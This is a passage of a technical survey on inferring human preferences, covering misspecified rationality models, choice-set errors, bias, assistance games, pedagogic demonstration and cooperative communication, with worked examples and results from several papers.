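Skalse and Abate's result that any β will do holds with unlimited data, when the learner is free to choose any scale for the rewards. It therefore doesn't contradict the earlier finding that assuming too high a β can badly mislead a learner. In the café example, the assumed β could determine which drink a sceptical learner thought the person preferred after a single choice, but learners that assumed different values of β would agree on the ranking after many more choices.

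An error in β distorts more than the overall scale of the inferred preferences when a learner combines kinds of feedback whose true β differs. If people are more reliable in comparisons than in demonstrations, a learner that assumes the same β for both will exaggerate the differences it infers from comparisons relative to those it infers from demonstrations. It might then wrongly conclude that something it learned about from comparisons matters more than something it learned about from demonstrations.

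### A more hopeful bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether better models of people lead to better inferences. They measure a model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real policy, which is zero if the two give the same probabilities and grows as the model's predictions get worse. The reward function has unknown parameters θ, and the learner picks the values that make the observed choices most probable.

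Their first, pessimistic result is that when actions are continuous, such as positions on a dial from 0 to 1, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the learner's model in every situation and still mislead the learner almost completely. Suppose someone likes low settings but has a quirk that makes them overvalue a range of settings near 1, and the range is so narrow that the quirk hardly changes their overall behaviour. If the only setting the learner sees falls in that range, it will infer that the person likes high settings. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the quirk would have to fall exactly where the data are.

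Their second result is the hopeful one:

average of ‖θ′ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

θ′ is what the learner infers, and θ is what it would have inferred from the same data with the correct model. The average on the right covers the situations the person actually encounters. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the bound on the squared error in the rewards, which reduces the bound on the error itself by about 29%.

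The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. If the logarithm of an action's probability is plotted against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least c, so it can have only one peak. Hong and colleagues give the intuition that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. They also found an exception in a small grid, where going up is the best action if θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. Seeing someone go up then suggests that θ is either low or high, and a small error in the model could lead the learner to infer the wrong one.

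Even where the assumption holds, the bound can be loose. For a café customer with a β of 1 who chooses coffee with probability p, the curvature is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an undecided customer but only 0.0099 for one who takes coffee 99% of the time. If the learner has to allow for customers as decided as the second, 2/c is at least 202. The bound would then allow the inferred difference between coffee and tea to be wrong by 1.4 units at a KL divergence of 0.01, which is roughly the error in predicting 66% when the truth is 73%.

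Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence that results from a wrong discount rate or wrong beliefs about the dynamics. These bounds are even looser. If a person's discount rate is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.8, the upper bound in the kitchen example is 100, while the actual divergence for the choice between grinding and tea is about 0.03.

Their experiments are more encouraging than these constants. In three gridworlds, simulated people could head for a distant goal past lava or stop at a nearer spot worth 1, and the learner had to infer the value of the distant goal. Some of the people underestimated their chance of slipping, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, the error in the inferred value rose less than proportionally with the divergence. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. There, the learner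 had to infer the pad's location.

Ten people then played Lunar Lander. They tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate their play and gave the learner a series of models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play. The more weight the mixture gave the imitation policy, the more accurately the learner located the landing pad. This is evidence that human errors aren't adversarial in the way the first theorem requires. But the models improved by moving closer to a copy of the same players' behaviour, whereas a researcher who writes a model by hand may fix one error and introduce another. The learner also had to infer only one number in each experiment.

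### Which assumptions cause the disagreement

Both sets of theorems can be right because they describe different problems. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best. In the kitchen, this is reasonable if only the value of coffee is unknown, and a small error in the discount rate then has a small effect. If the value of grinding is also unknown, the assumption fails, because the learner can raise one value and lower the other without changing any predicted choice. Skalse and Abate use these combinations of values in their theorems.

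Strong log-concavity excludes the same combinations. When two reward functions predict identical choices, the curve between them can be flat, but the assumption requires it to bend by at least c. Taken literally, this means every choice in every situation must depend on every unknown part of the reward function, and few realistic tasks would meet that condition. Skalse and Abate call the assumption opaque and object that Hong and colleagues don't establish when it should hold.

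The third difference is the distance measure. Hong and colleagues use squared Euclidean distance, which treats a tiny preference for coffee and a tiny preference for tea as nearly the same. They accept that a small error in θ doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a new environment could magnify it. STARC better measures whether the learner would choose the right policy in a given environment, but it exaggerates errors about things the person hardly cares about.

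Skalse and Abate's theorems also concern the worst case, so a guarantee can fail because of a single pair of reward functions. They don't show that a typical learner with sensible prior beliefs would infer that someone loves grinding beans. The practical lesson for designers is to use whatever they already know about the rewards, because a better behavioural model alone can't rule out the strange reward functions.

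### Options the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed a cheaper, larger pack in dull packaging. A learner that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

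Suppose she did notice a third option, a tiny packet that was even worse value, and rejected it. If she wants value for money, the cheap pack is worth 1 to her, the flashy pack 0 and the tiny packet −1. The learner assigns equal prior probability to these preferences and their exact reverse, and it assumes a β of 1. Its conclusion depends on which options it assumes she considered.

| Options the learner assumes | Confidence that she wants value for money |
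|---|---|
| Flashy pack and tiny packet (correct) | 73% |
| All three | 50% |
| Flashy pack and cheap pack | 27% |

In the last row, she seems to have chosen the worst option available, so the learner moves towards the opposite of the truth. Adding the tiny packet prevents this because she now seems to have rejected something worse as well as something better.

Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated walkers who had overlooked the best path through a grid with lava. When the learner's list of options included every path the walker had considered, the average loss was 0.23 and the largest was 1.64. When the list left out some of those paths, the average was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. The median loss was zero in both cases, so the averages reflect a few very large losses.

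The researchers suggest erring towards a longer list of options, but this isn't always safe. In another test, the walker considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the learner's list also included a path that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. This addition alone led to a loss of 0.67. The researchers mostly chose the lists at random, so it is unclear how often real oversights would cause disasters. Showing people two options side by side largely avoids the problem, because the learner then knows what people are choosing between.

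### Why a biased person can reveal more

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that a biased person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, if the learner has the correct model of the bias. Bias can lead people with different preferences to act differently in situations where rational people would all act the same way.

One example is a driver merging between two cars. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges in the same way whether or not they care about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake by going off the road, while one who doesn't care merges normally. The short-sighted driver's preferences are therefore easier to infer, even though they drive worse.

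The researchers use mutual information to measure how much behaviour reveals about the reward function. It is the average amount by which seeing the behaviour reduces the learner's uncertainty. In the driving simulation, the learner considered four reward functions. Drivers who planned 7 steps ahead revealed 0.004 units of information, while drivers who planned 3 steps ahead revealed 0.696, about as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question. Seeing the drivers who planned 3 steps ahead roughly doubled the probability the learner gave to the true reward function, from a quarter to a half.

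They also simulated eight kinds of bias in small random decision problems. For seven of the biases, including optimism and short-sightedness, at least one level of bias made the rewards easier to infer than perfect rationality did. The exception was a distorted view of gains and losses. Extreme levels of bias often made inference harder.

The advantage disappears if the learner has the wrong model. When it treated these biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In one grid, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because they can't see the one further away. A Boltzmann learner concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

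But the learner didn't need a perfect model. Modelling the right type of bias was often enough to beat the Boltzmann assumption, even if the learner misjudged how strong the bias was. The learner also beat that assumption when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and a steep discount rate. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's result about discount rates, because Chan and colleagues averaged over a small set of possible reward functions, none of which resembled that of someone who loves grinding beans but hates coffee.

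### Learning the planner from data

A designer could let the learner work out how people plan instead of choosing a bias to model. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with a neural network that takes an environment and a reward function and produces a policy. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they needed extra assumptions. They assumed that people plan the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the learner knows the reward function for some tasks or that people are close to optimal.

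When the rewards for some tasks are known, the learner first adjusts the network until it reproduces the person's behaviour on those tasks. It then freezes the network and adjusts the rewards for the other tasks until the predicted behaviour matches the person's. When no rewards are known, it first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together. The imitation step is essential because without it, the learner could interpret a person pursuing a reward as trying to avoid it, and it earned only 2.6% of the available reward.

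They tested these methods on 12 simulated people in random 14-by-14 grids. The table shows how much reward an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. "Exact" means the learner calculated the optimal plan almost exactly instead of using the network.

| Simulated person | Exact, assumes optimal | Network, assumes Boltzmann | Network, some rewards known | Network, starts from optimal |
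|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Naive about present bias | 96.1 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Optimal with random errors | 8.7 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Naive with random errors | 47.7 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Average of all 12 | 71.9 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming one, but Shah and colleagues stress how much accuracy they lost by using a network. For the naive person without random errors, the exact calculation did better than either learned planner, even though its model of the person was wrong. This is partly because the learner only had to identify the best square, which a naive person usually reached in the end. The exact calculation failed badly when people made random errors, which its model didn't allow for.

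The learner needed 8,000 demonstrations, far more than one person could reasonably provide, and no real people took part. Better networks could reduce the loss of accuracy, but the method would still fail if people used task-specific rules of thumb.

The later paper *Supervised Reward Inference* leaves out the planner and trains a model to infer a reward function directly from behaviour, even if the behaviour is suboptimal in arbitrary ways. Someone still has to supply training examples in which the person's reward function is known.

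### Training people to fit the model

The opposite remedy is to keep the model and change how people respond. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) applies this to people who compare short clips of behaviour. These comparisons are ambiguous because raters can use different standards. If one clip shows someone grinding coffee beans and another shows them making tea, a rater who counts the reward so far prefers the tea, which has a reward of 3 against −1 for grinding, while a rater who judges the quality of the decision prefers the grinding, which leads to coffee and has the higher Q-value. A learner that assumes the wrong kind of rater will draw the wrong conclusion from an honest answer.

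The researchers tested three ways to bring people's answers closer to a chosen model. The first was to show people the quantities they would compare if they followed the model. This requires already knowing the reward function, so it only demonstrates that the idea can work. The second was to train people to follow the model. The third was to change the wording of the question, which made answers fit the model better, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings.

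Changing the question takes much less work than collecting thousands of demonstrations, and it suits RLHF, where the designer controls what people see. It can't help a learner that watches people go about their lives. It may also help less with language models, because raters usually compare single answers, and the different preference models are largely the same for those.

Training raters to apply a formula may also lead them to leave out things they care about that the formula doesn't cover. Their answers would then fit the model better but reveal less about their preferences. Researchers can check for this in an experiment where they chose the reward function, but not when they are trying to infer it.

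Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly on purpose when they demonstrate a task, because this can reveal more about what they want. For this to work, people would have to be short-sighted in the way the learner expects, and the researchers haven't tested the method on real people.

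## Demonstrators who want to be understood

People who know that a learner is watching may choose informative actions without being trained to, because they want its help later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of someone who shows a robot where the spare coffee is kept, even though nobody needs it that morning. This person is a pedagogic demonstrator, who chooses actions partly for what they reveal about the goal, whereas the literal demonstrator of standard IRL just does the task.

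### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the person and the learner as two players in a game they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which later papers mostly call an assistance game. The game starts with a random draw of the state of the world and of a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. Both players know how likely each θ was, but only the person sees which one was drawn. At every step, both observe the state, choose an action and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H is the person's action and a_R is the learner's.

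This reward has no separate term for teaching or learning. The person has a reason to teach because a learner that knows θ will obtain more reward for both of them. Economists study a similar problem between employers and employees, but employees also have desires of their own. In an assistance game, all the difficulty comes from the learner's ignorance of θ.

Games with private information are usually very hard to solve. The learner has to form a belief about θ, the person has to guess that belief, the learner has to guess what the person guessed, and so on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this regress by imagining a coordinator that sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the learner an action and gives the person a rule, such as "grind beans if you want coffee, boil water if you want tea". The person looks up their θ in the rule and acts. Because the coordinator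 wrote the rule, it can use Bayes' theorem to update its belief about θ from the person's action.

This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem for a single decision-maker who can't see part of the state. The POMDP's state is just the pair (s, θ), so some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current s and the learner's belief about θ.

No such coordinator exists. The reduction finds the best the two players could do if they agreed on a complete set of rules before the person learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call such coordination "clearly infeasible in reality" and leave open how two independent players would arrive at matching rules.

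### Paperclips and staples

Their main example shows why doing the task as well as possible isn't always the best demonstration. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The learner then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

A literal demonstrator makes two paperclips if θ is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below. They make one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5, when all three options are worth the same. A learner that expects this and sees two paperclips concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. Ninety paperclips are then worth 67.5 on average, while 50 of each are worth 50, so the learner makes 90 paperclips. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 staples if it sees two staples, and 50 of each if it sees one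 of each.

Now suppose the person anticipates these replies. Their options are worth the following in total:

- two paperclips: 2θ + 90θ = 92θ
- one of each: 1 + 50 = 51
- two staples: 92(1 − θ)

Making one of each is therefore the best choice when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. A person whose θ is 0.49 slightly prefers staples. If they make two staples, the learner makes 90 more, for a total value of 46.92. If they make one of each, the items they make are worth 0.02 less to them, but the total value is 51.

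The learner should now revise how it interprets the person's choice. Two paperclips mean that θ is above 0.554, with an average of 0.777, while one of each means that θ is in the middle band, with an average of 0.5. The learner's best replies are the same three as before, so the person has no reason to change either, and the two policies are in equilibrium after a single revision.

This example shows that literal demonstration isn't always the best way to teach a learner that assumes it. People who understand how an IRL system works may therefore have a good reason to violate its assumptions.

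The average gain is small. A literal demonstrator and a learner that expects one earn 69.00 on average, compared with 69.27 in the equilibrium and 69.28 if the learner could see θ. Teaching recovers nearly all of what the pair loses because the learner can't see θ, but that loss is small here because most values of θ are far from the middle.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a larger task, in which a person steers a robot across a map and the robot later has to navigate alone from a random position. A literal demonstrator drives to the most rewarding spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the map. The alternative demonstrator picks the route with the highest score on this formula:

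score = reward along the route − η × (difference in features)²

The features measure how close the route passes to certain landmarks. The difference is between this route's features and those the robot would expect, on average, from someone with the person's preferences. The constant η sets how much the person cares about teaching. In one example, this demonstrator visited both rewarding areas on the map. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot lost less reward after these demonstrations than after literal ones.

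The robot did best when it assumed a moderately noisy demonstrator. If it assumed random movement, it learned nothing from the route. If it assumed a perfect demonstrator, many different preferences led to the same predicted route, so the person could not show which was correct.

### A learner that expects to be taught

In the paperclip game, the learner's new interpretation of the person's actions didn't change its replies. In most games it would, and the person would then have to adjust again. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) looks for the point where these adjustments stop. In its model, the person is pedagogic and makes Boltzmann errors, while the learner is pragmatic, meaning it interprets actions as deliberate hints, much as a listener takes "some of the guests have left" to mean that some are still there.

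Let b be the learner's belief about θ, and let Q be the total reward that the pair can expect after a given pair of actions. The person sees the learner's action before choosing their own. The equilibrium has to satisfy three equations at once:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × b(θ)

Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) = R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ × average of Q(s′, b′, a_H′, a_R′; θ)

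The first equation is the Boltzmann formula, except that Q now depends on what the learner believes. The person therefore favours actions that leave the learner well informed, but only to the extent that this leads to better help. The second is Bayes' theorem, using the choice probabilities of a pedagogic person instead of a literal one. In the third, the primes mark the next step, and a_R′ is the action that looks best to the learner under its new belief.

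The equations are circular, because Q depends on the new belief, the new belief depends on the choice probabilities, and the choice probabilities depend on Q. Fisac and colleagues solve them backwards in time. At the last step, the choice can't influence any future help, so Q is just the reward. They then find values that satisfy all three equations one step earlier, and repeat this until they reach the first step.

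In one test of the method, set in a simulated kitchen, a person wants soup but the robot starts out believing that they want salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Only the salad needs spinach, and only the robot can purée the tomatoes for the soup. On the second turn, the person waits. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach to remove any doubt, so it infers soup and finishes the dish. A literal robot that sees the same actions fails to infer the recipe.

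With four possible recipes and no initial bias, the pairs completed the right dish this often:

| Person's β | Literal person and learner | Pedagogic person and pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching barely helps at a β of 1, when the person's errors obscure the hints, but it more than doubles the success rate at a β of 5. These conditions are ideal because each simulated person behaves exactly as the learner expects and knows what the learner currently believes. A pragmatic learner can do badly with someone who isn't teaching, as the next section discusses.

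### Why a single round of reasoning can be enough

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identify a class of games in which the circular equations are easy to solve. In their example, a person and a robot are building a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The shape can be wide, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or tall, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

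Suppose the person wants the wide shape and puts a block at the side. A literal person who wanted the tall shape would also do this half the time. If the robot initially gave the wide shape a probability of b, Bayes' theorem raises this to 2b / (1 + b). If b is 0.2, the new probability is only one third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. Starting on top wouldn't have helped the person, because the wide shape has no block there. Assuming that people never make mistakes doesn't help the robot either. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling.

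The ceiling disappears once the person thinks about how the robot will respond. If someone who wants the tall shape starts at the side, a literal robot that occasionally errs might add another block at the side. Starting on top is safer because only the tall shape has a block there. A perfectly rational person who wants the tall shape will therefore always start on top, however small the risk, so a first block at the side can only mean the wide shape.

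Real people are less exact. If the person has a β of 5 and imagines a literal robot with a β of 1, the pragmatic learner becomes 71% confident in the wide shape, which is enough for it to place its block correctly.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for perfectly rational players, this one round of reasoning reaches an optimal equilibrium if each goal has signalling actions that no other goal shares and the person loses nothing by using them. The paperclip game fails the second condition, because a person with a θ of 0.49 has to give up 0.02 to be understood. The method also doesn't cover goals that the person can reveal only over several steps.

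### Two conventions can both be stable

Fisac and colleagues point out that an assistance game can have several equilibria. Suppose a person can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Under the obvious convention, each button stands for the object of its own colour. But the reverse convention is also stable, because if the robot responds to the blue button with the red object, anyone who wants the red object should press blue.

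The paperclip game also has a reversed equilibrium. A person who likes paperclips makes two staples, the learner takes this as a request for paperclips, and it makes 90 of them. For someone with a θ of 0.8, the total is worth 0.4 + 72 = 72.4, only slightly less than the 73.6 from the natural convention. Neither player would gain by switching alone. But if the person follows the reversed convention and the learner follows the natural one, the learner makes 90 staples and the total is 18.4. The players share a reward function and each follows a policy from a good equilibrium, yet they do much worse than a literal pair.

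People often settle such problems by choosing whichever option stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use literal behaviour as the focal point. Both players must start from the same idea of how a literal person would act. If they reason forward from there, they arrive at the same convention, which in the paperclip game is the natural one.

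### The recursive theory of communication

Cognitive scientists have a closely related theory of how people teach each other, from which Fisac and colleagues took their approach. A teacher picks an example d to convey an idea h. The teacher's choice depends on what the learner will infer, and the learner's inference depends on how the teacher chooses:

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P_learner(h)

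P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d) × P_teacher(d)

*Optimal Cooperative Inference* (2017) describes a simple way to solve this pair of equations. The players start from a shared table of which examples fit which ideas. If all ideas and examples are equally likely beforehand, they rescale the columns so each adds up to 1, then do the same to the rows, and repeat both steps until the numbers converge.

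In the block game, a block at the side fits both shapes, while a block on top fits only the tall one. A literal learner who starts with even odds and sees a block at the side gives the wide shape a probability of 67%. Each further round of rescaling raises this probability, first to 80%, then to 86%, and eventually towards 100%. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (2018) uses a case with the same structure to show that an ambiguous example can come to have one definite meaning. The process takes many rounds because this teacher chooses examples in proportion to how well they work, whereas Lazarski and Fernández Fisac need only one round because their person always chooses the best action.

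*A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) brings these and other models into a single framework. It classifies the method of Fisac and colleagues as a one-step approximation to the full recursion, although Fisac and colleagues define their solution as a fixed point. In simulations where the two players started from slightly different tables, the full recursion was more robust than a one-step version. It also gave a more natural reading of number words. Listeners take "two of three apples are red" to mean exactly two, although the statement is literally true when all three are red. The full recursion reproduced this reading for every number, while the one-step version conveyed the right number only half the time.

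Wang and colleagues also prove that small differences between the players' tables lead to only small differences in their final policies, provided that the players aren't too greedy. A parameter, λ, sets how greedy they are and works much like the rationality parameter. Suppose the person finds it slightly more natural for the blue button to mean the blue object, by 51 to 49, while the learner leans the other way by the same margin. With λ at 1, the buttons convey almost nothing, and the learner brings the right object about half the time. With λ at 100, each player almost always follows their own convention, and the learner is right only 4% of the time, compared with 96% if both had leaned the same way.

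The recursive theory differs from an assistance game mainly in its purpose. In the recursive theory, communication succeeds when the learner ends up with the right belief. In an assistance game, a correct belief is useful only if it changes what the learner does, and the person has to weigh that benefit against what they lose by taking the action that conveys the belief. For example, the person with a θ of 0.49 doesn't try to reveal their exact preference, because the learner only needs to know that it is somewhere in the middle.

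### Learning a convention by playing

Players who can't agree on a convention beforehand might still develop one over many games. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a repeated game in which the person's preference can change every round. The learner sees the person's action, responds, and then sees how much reward the pair received.

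In their solution, the person's algorithm works out a good convention from past preferences and changes it only rarely, while the learner's algorithm adapts quickly to whatever convention is in use. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. These limits apply to the worst case, so many actual games may be easier.

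The guarantee requires the person to follow a demanding algorithm too, choosing policies for both sides from the whole history of preferences. The result shows that two separate players can learn to coordinate, but not that people would do so on their own.

### From two recipes to ten thousand actions and more

The coordinator's problem grows very quickly with the number of possible values of θ, because a rule has to specify an action for each one. Suppose the person can add either of two ingredients or do nothing at each step. With six possible recipes, the person has 3⁶ = 729 possible rules, and the coordinator must combine each with the learner's three actions.

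Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid listing the rules. A plan for the learner includes its response to everything the person might do. Since the person knows θ, the algorithm can use the plan to calculate the person's best action for each θ. It then searches only over the learner's actions. The same calculation works for a person who makes Boltzmann errors.

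With three recipes, the older method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four or more, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one solved six recipes in 0.31 seconds. Some solutions involved elaborate teaching. In one game, a person who wants soup starts with tomatoes, which a sandwich doesn't need. A person who wants a sandwich does nothing on the first turn, purely as a signal, because any useful ingredient might suggest soup.

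Even these games had only a handful of goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the video game Minecraft in which an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses and over 20,000 possible actions, though most actions are unavailable at any moment. Each correct change to the building earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

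A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, did poorly at this. Early in training, the assistant's guesses were usually wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even with extra incentives to act, it built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict both the house and the person's next action, then uses these predictions to search through possible futures, as the program AlphaZero searches through chess moves. With the same simulated person, it built 27% of the house.

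Laidlaw and colleagues made the problem manageable by fixing a model of the person and training the assistant to respond to it as well as possible, instead of searching for an equilibrium. The model doesn't adapt to the new assistant, so any teaching behaviour in it has to come from the recordings used to build it. These covered 18 building sessions by five people, and an experienced player helped in half of the sessions. The best model combined imitation of these recordings with planning. Models that only planned built much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly.

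With this combined model, the assistant reduced the number of building actions the simulated person needed from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate the experienced helper reduced the number only to 241, though it had few recordings to learn from. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They particularly liked that after they corrected it by breaking one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others itself.

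These methods don't carry over directly to conversation, where there are too many possible goals and messages to list. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also assumes a fixed model of the user, but has a language model propose a few guesses about what the user wants and score how well each fits the conversation. The assistant then simulates the user's likely replies and plans one exchange ahead. On household tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of their preferences, compared with 44% for an assistant trained to ask clarifying questions.

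### When the person has to guess what the learner believes

A good teacher needs some idea of what the learner already thinks. Fisac and colleagues assume that the person knows this, and treat any misjudgement of it as part of the random error in the person's choices. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) models how the person guesses what the learner thinks. The simulated person tracks the learner's belief with a particle filter, much as Zhu and colleagues' learner tracked a forgetful person's memory. The simulated person still makes Boltzmann errors.

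In the larger of their simulated kitchens, with up to ten recipes, this method earned more reward than three earlier ones, including a version of Malik and colleagues' algorithm that allows for errors but ignores the guessing. When the person's β was 0.5, they acted so erratically that neither side ever worked out what the other believed. The person's estimate of the learner's belief became accurate after about 260 steps at a β of 1, 140 at a β of 5 and 80 at a β of 10.

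Yet the learner ended up less sure of the person's true preference at a β of 10 than at 5. A person can know exactly what the learner believes while the learner is still wrong about them. Li and colleagues suggest that highly rational people take fewer instructive actions. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the results of Fisac and colleagues, whose perfectly rational person taught the learner successfully every time. The algorithm may be responsible, because the learner interprets each action as if the person already knew what the learner believes, and that assumption is wrong until the person's estimate of the learner's belief is accurate.

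## Whether people teach, and which assumption is safer

Most demonstrators in the games above were simulations that taught exactly as the learner assumed. Real people may teach differently or not at all, and it's usually unclear in advance which they will do. A learner that assumes teaching may treat an ordinary action as a hint, while one that doesn't may miss a deliberate hint.

### Showing and doing

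People change their behaviour when they are asked to teach. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, recruited 60 people online and had them cross a small grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (no penalty) or dangerous (a loss of 2 points), which makes 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. Every participant played a round with each reward function and knew which colours were safe.

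One group played for points worth two cents each. The other group did too, but the researchers told them that another person would watch their moves and then cross a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus.

The first group took efficient routes. The second group visited several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth between safe colours. On average, they revisited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the first group. These detours are informative because someone who lost 2 points on every purple tile would be unlikely to keep stepping on purple. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumed that nobody was teaching, inferred the rewards more accurately from the second group.

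These participants gave up almost nothing by teaching, though. Safe tiles and extra steps carried no penalty, and both groups earned about the same number of points. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much people would give up to teach, as the person with a θ of 0.49 must in the paperclip game.

### One walk past the grass

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which wrong assumption does more harm. They compare a literal learner with one that expects to be taught. They call the second learner pedagogic, while Fisac and colleagues call it pragmatic.

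In one example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. The pavement is always allowed, and nobody walks on forbidden grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal walker walks on it half the time, while a pedagogic walker always does, to show the robot that it is allowed.

Suppose the learner starts with even odds and sees the person take the pavement. For a literal learner, the probability that the grass is allowed becomes

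(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3

A pedagogic learner reasons that a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed, so its probability falls to 0.

If the person is teaching, the literal learner is too cautious, but its estimate moves in the right direction. Two more walks on the pavement would lower its probability that the grass is allowed to 1/5 and then 1/9. If the person isn't teaching and the grass is allowed, the pedagogic learner has a 50% chance of becoming certain after a single walk that the grass isn't allowed. It can't recover, because Bayes' theorem never raises a probability of zero. A practical learner would allow for slips and stop just short of zero, but it would still be far too confident.

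The table scores each pairing by the squared difference between the learner's probability that the grass is allowed and the truth, which is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The scores are averages after one walk, with both possibilities equally likely.

| Person | Learner | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
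| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.25 |

A learner that ignored the walk and kept its probability at one half would also score 0.25. In this example, wrongly assuming that the person is teaching is therefore as bad as not watching them at all.

### Why the ranking always holds

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings come in this order, possibly with ties, in any game where the person and the learner share a payoff. Let H₀ be the literal person and R₀ the learner's best reply to that person. H₁ is the pedagogic person, who adapts to R₀, and R₁ is the learner's best reply to H₁. If U is the shared payoff, then

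U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best reply to H₁.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because the person moves from H₀ to H₁ in order to do better with R₀, or at least no worse.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best reply to H₀.

A literal learner paired with a teacher is safer than a pedagogic learner paired with a literal person. The teacher designs the lesson for a literal learner, so that mismatch does less harm. A literal person isn't trying to teach, so a pedagogic learner infers messages from their behaviour that they didn't intend.

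The person can make any mistakes in teaching and the proof still works, as long as their teaching helps a literal learner at least as much as simply doing the task would. If clumsy teaching confuses the learner so much that it helps less than that, the proof's middle step fails.

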